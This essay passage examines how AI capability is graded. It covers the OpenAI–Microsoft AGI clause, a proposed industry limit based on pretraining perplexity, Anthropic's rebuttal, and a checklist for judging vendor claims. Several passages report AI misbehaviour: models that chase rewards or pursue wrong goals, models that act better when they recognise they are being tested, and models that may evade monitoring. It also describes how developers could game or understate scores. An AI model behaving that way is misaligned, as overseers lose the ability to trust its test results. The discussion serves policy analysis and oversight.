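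The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used the vaguest trigger of all. Under the original terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, so billions of dollars depended on a definition that researchers couldn't agree on. According to press reports in late 2024, the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which required AGI to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, even if OpenAI achieves AGI before then. In April 2026 they also changed the payments, so that OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves.

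The two companies eventually replaced the definition with a date, which nobody can dispute. A regulator can't do the same, because a date doesn't depend on what the system can do. But the history shows that when so much money depends on a level, it needs a precise test or a judge both sides accept, preferably both.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different kind of trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first pretrain a language model, teaching it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of writing. They then train it further, including with reinforcement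 learning, in which the model gets rewards for good results.

Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens, and the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, and the cube root of 0.1 is 0.46, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 2.15. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Companies usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss and which is 0.77 here.

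Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the losses that Pachocki published and the abilities he linked to them. The two middle columns below show those losses converted, on the usual assumption that they are natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability for the right token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
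| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model began solving long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Ability doesn't rise evenly along this scale, which is Pachocki's main reason for wanting a limit. He expects more surprising abilities in the last row's range but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could contribute to an "avalanche" of better pretraining methods as early as 2027, faster than monitoring will improve. Companies would need to reach an agreed milestone to pass the first limit, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

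In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its competitors held themselves to similar standards.

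Perplexity doesn't quite fit the proposal's aim, because it measures how well a model predicts a text, whereas an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Altman and Brockman give no human score and no number for the limit, so policymakers can't yet tell from their proposal how far above people a model with a given loss would be.

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with the measure that Pachocki had already identified himself. Companies use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable. Progress on the scale will therefore appear to slow near that minimum, while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability.

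Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and welcomed the exchange of data, but argued that a limit needs more than this one measure. His best evidence concerns the gains after pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number.

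| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, so outsiders can't check them exactly, but the pattern is too large to be an accident of scoring. OpenAI's graph shows the same pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ in loss, although nearly three years separate them.

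Kaplan's other objection is that companies could easily game the measure. IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people are rewarded for hitting it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model trained never to write the letter Z would give a probability of zero to every word containing one. Its perplexity would be infinite, which would satisfy any limit, but it would be nearly as capable as before. An inspector would notice this at once, but would find it harder to object if a company changed how it splits text into tokens or trained a model to predict several tokens at a time, since there could be honest reasons for either.

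A company that advertises a grandmaster title wants the highest score possible, and the generous test conditions behind many published results help raise it. But when a rule limits systems above a certain level, a company has a reason to score low. Some chess players similarly lose games on purpose to lower their ratings and enter a weaker section with prize money. An official therefore needs to know what a company stands to gain from a grade before deciding whether to look for a score that is too high or too low.

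Kaplan also worries that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. He has some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its small model, and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But he adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the larger models may score better partly because they are better at behaving well under observation.

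Neither objection makes a perplexity limit useless, since it may still slow progress. Ivanov estimated the slowdown in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume that the leading companies' models follow the same pattern. If they did, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 months.

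Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, support a limit for this reason but prefer other proposals. They are more concerned about unused progress. Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better training methods they couldn't use. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods, AI abilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. They want outside auditors to read each company's training code and data, whereas Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce it.

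Kaplan would combine a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. A company could manipulate the index too, by withholding a model's best tools or not trying hard to get good answers from it. But a developer would struggle to fake all three measures in the same direction while an auditor was watching, and this is a better argument for his plan than any claim that one measure is sound.

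### Names that drift and definitions that carry values

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to measure superintelligence, the United States government had already applied the term to all AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, so the official term covers even a program that filters spam. Two months later, Altman and Brockman used the word in a narrower sense when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

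The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the new name did not add or remove obligations for any system. It did make the word "superintelligence" less precise. Morris and colleagues reserve the word for their highest level of general AI, where they place no existing system. An official who searches agency documents for it will now find software as ordinary as spam filters, and a legislator who reads that a department has "adopted Super Intelligence" cannot tell what the department bought. By contrast, "grandmaster" began as loose praise and became a title with fixed requirements.

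Borhane Blili-Hamelin and other researchers argued in 2024 that even a precise definition of AGI would mislead, because it presents choices about values as technical findings. The definitions that Morris and colleagues compare illustrate this concern. Suleyman's test rewards a system for making money by any means, and Morris and colleagues worry that aiming only at profit would itself be a safety risk. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which leaves it uncertain how much credit emotional intelligence or art would get. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would require a system to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which makes having a body part of general intelligence. Under some of these definitions, a system might count as AGI without being able to do anything done by a person who spends the day caring for a parent without pay.

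Morris and colleagues try to meet this objection by asking for tasks that people value socially and artistically as well as economically. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and so far that has mostly been researchers and companies. But someone also decided that driving tests should include parking, and few people think this makes the tests worthless. The critics make a stronger case for openness about who chose the tasks and why than for abandoning grading. A government that refuses to define what it cares about will end up using a company's definition.

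The perplexity proposal contains a value judgement that no measure could remove. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman's view that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Better tests could show a parliament how far ahead a system is, but the parliament would still have to judge how far is acceptable.

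### Questions to ask about a grade

Suppose a company offers a health ministry a system that reads chest X-rays "at expert level". The ministry could ask these questions before signing a contract.

1. **Better than whom?** Beating 90% of all doctors is much easier than beating 90% of the radiologists who read chest X-rays every day.
2. **Who ran the test, and can anyone repeat it?** If the company did, the ministry should have somebody on its own side who is able to judge the work.
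3. **Were the images new to the system, and do they resemble ours?** Clear pictures from one modern hospital say little about old machines in a rural clinic.
4. **Which version took the test, with how many attempts and at what cost?** The grade belongs to that version under those conditions, and the company may plan to sell a cheaper one.
5. **How often is it wrong, and in what way?** A healthy patient sent for a second scan loses an afternoon, while a patient with a missed tumour may lose much more.
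6. **What will it do without a person checking?** A system that sorts the queue for a radiologist needs a different standard from one that sends patients home.
7. **How many hospitals will use it at once?** If all of them do, one fault will affect the whole country on the same day, and the ministry will need a way to notice.
8. **What does the company gain from this grade?** A seller has reason to overstate it. If reaching a certain level would bring new legal duties, the same company has reason to understate it.
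9. **What would make us test it again?** A new version, a new type of scanner or a change in who the patients are should each be enough.
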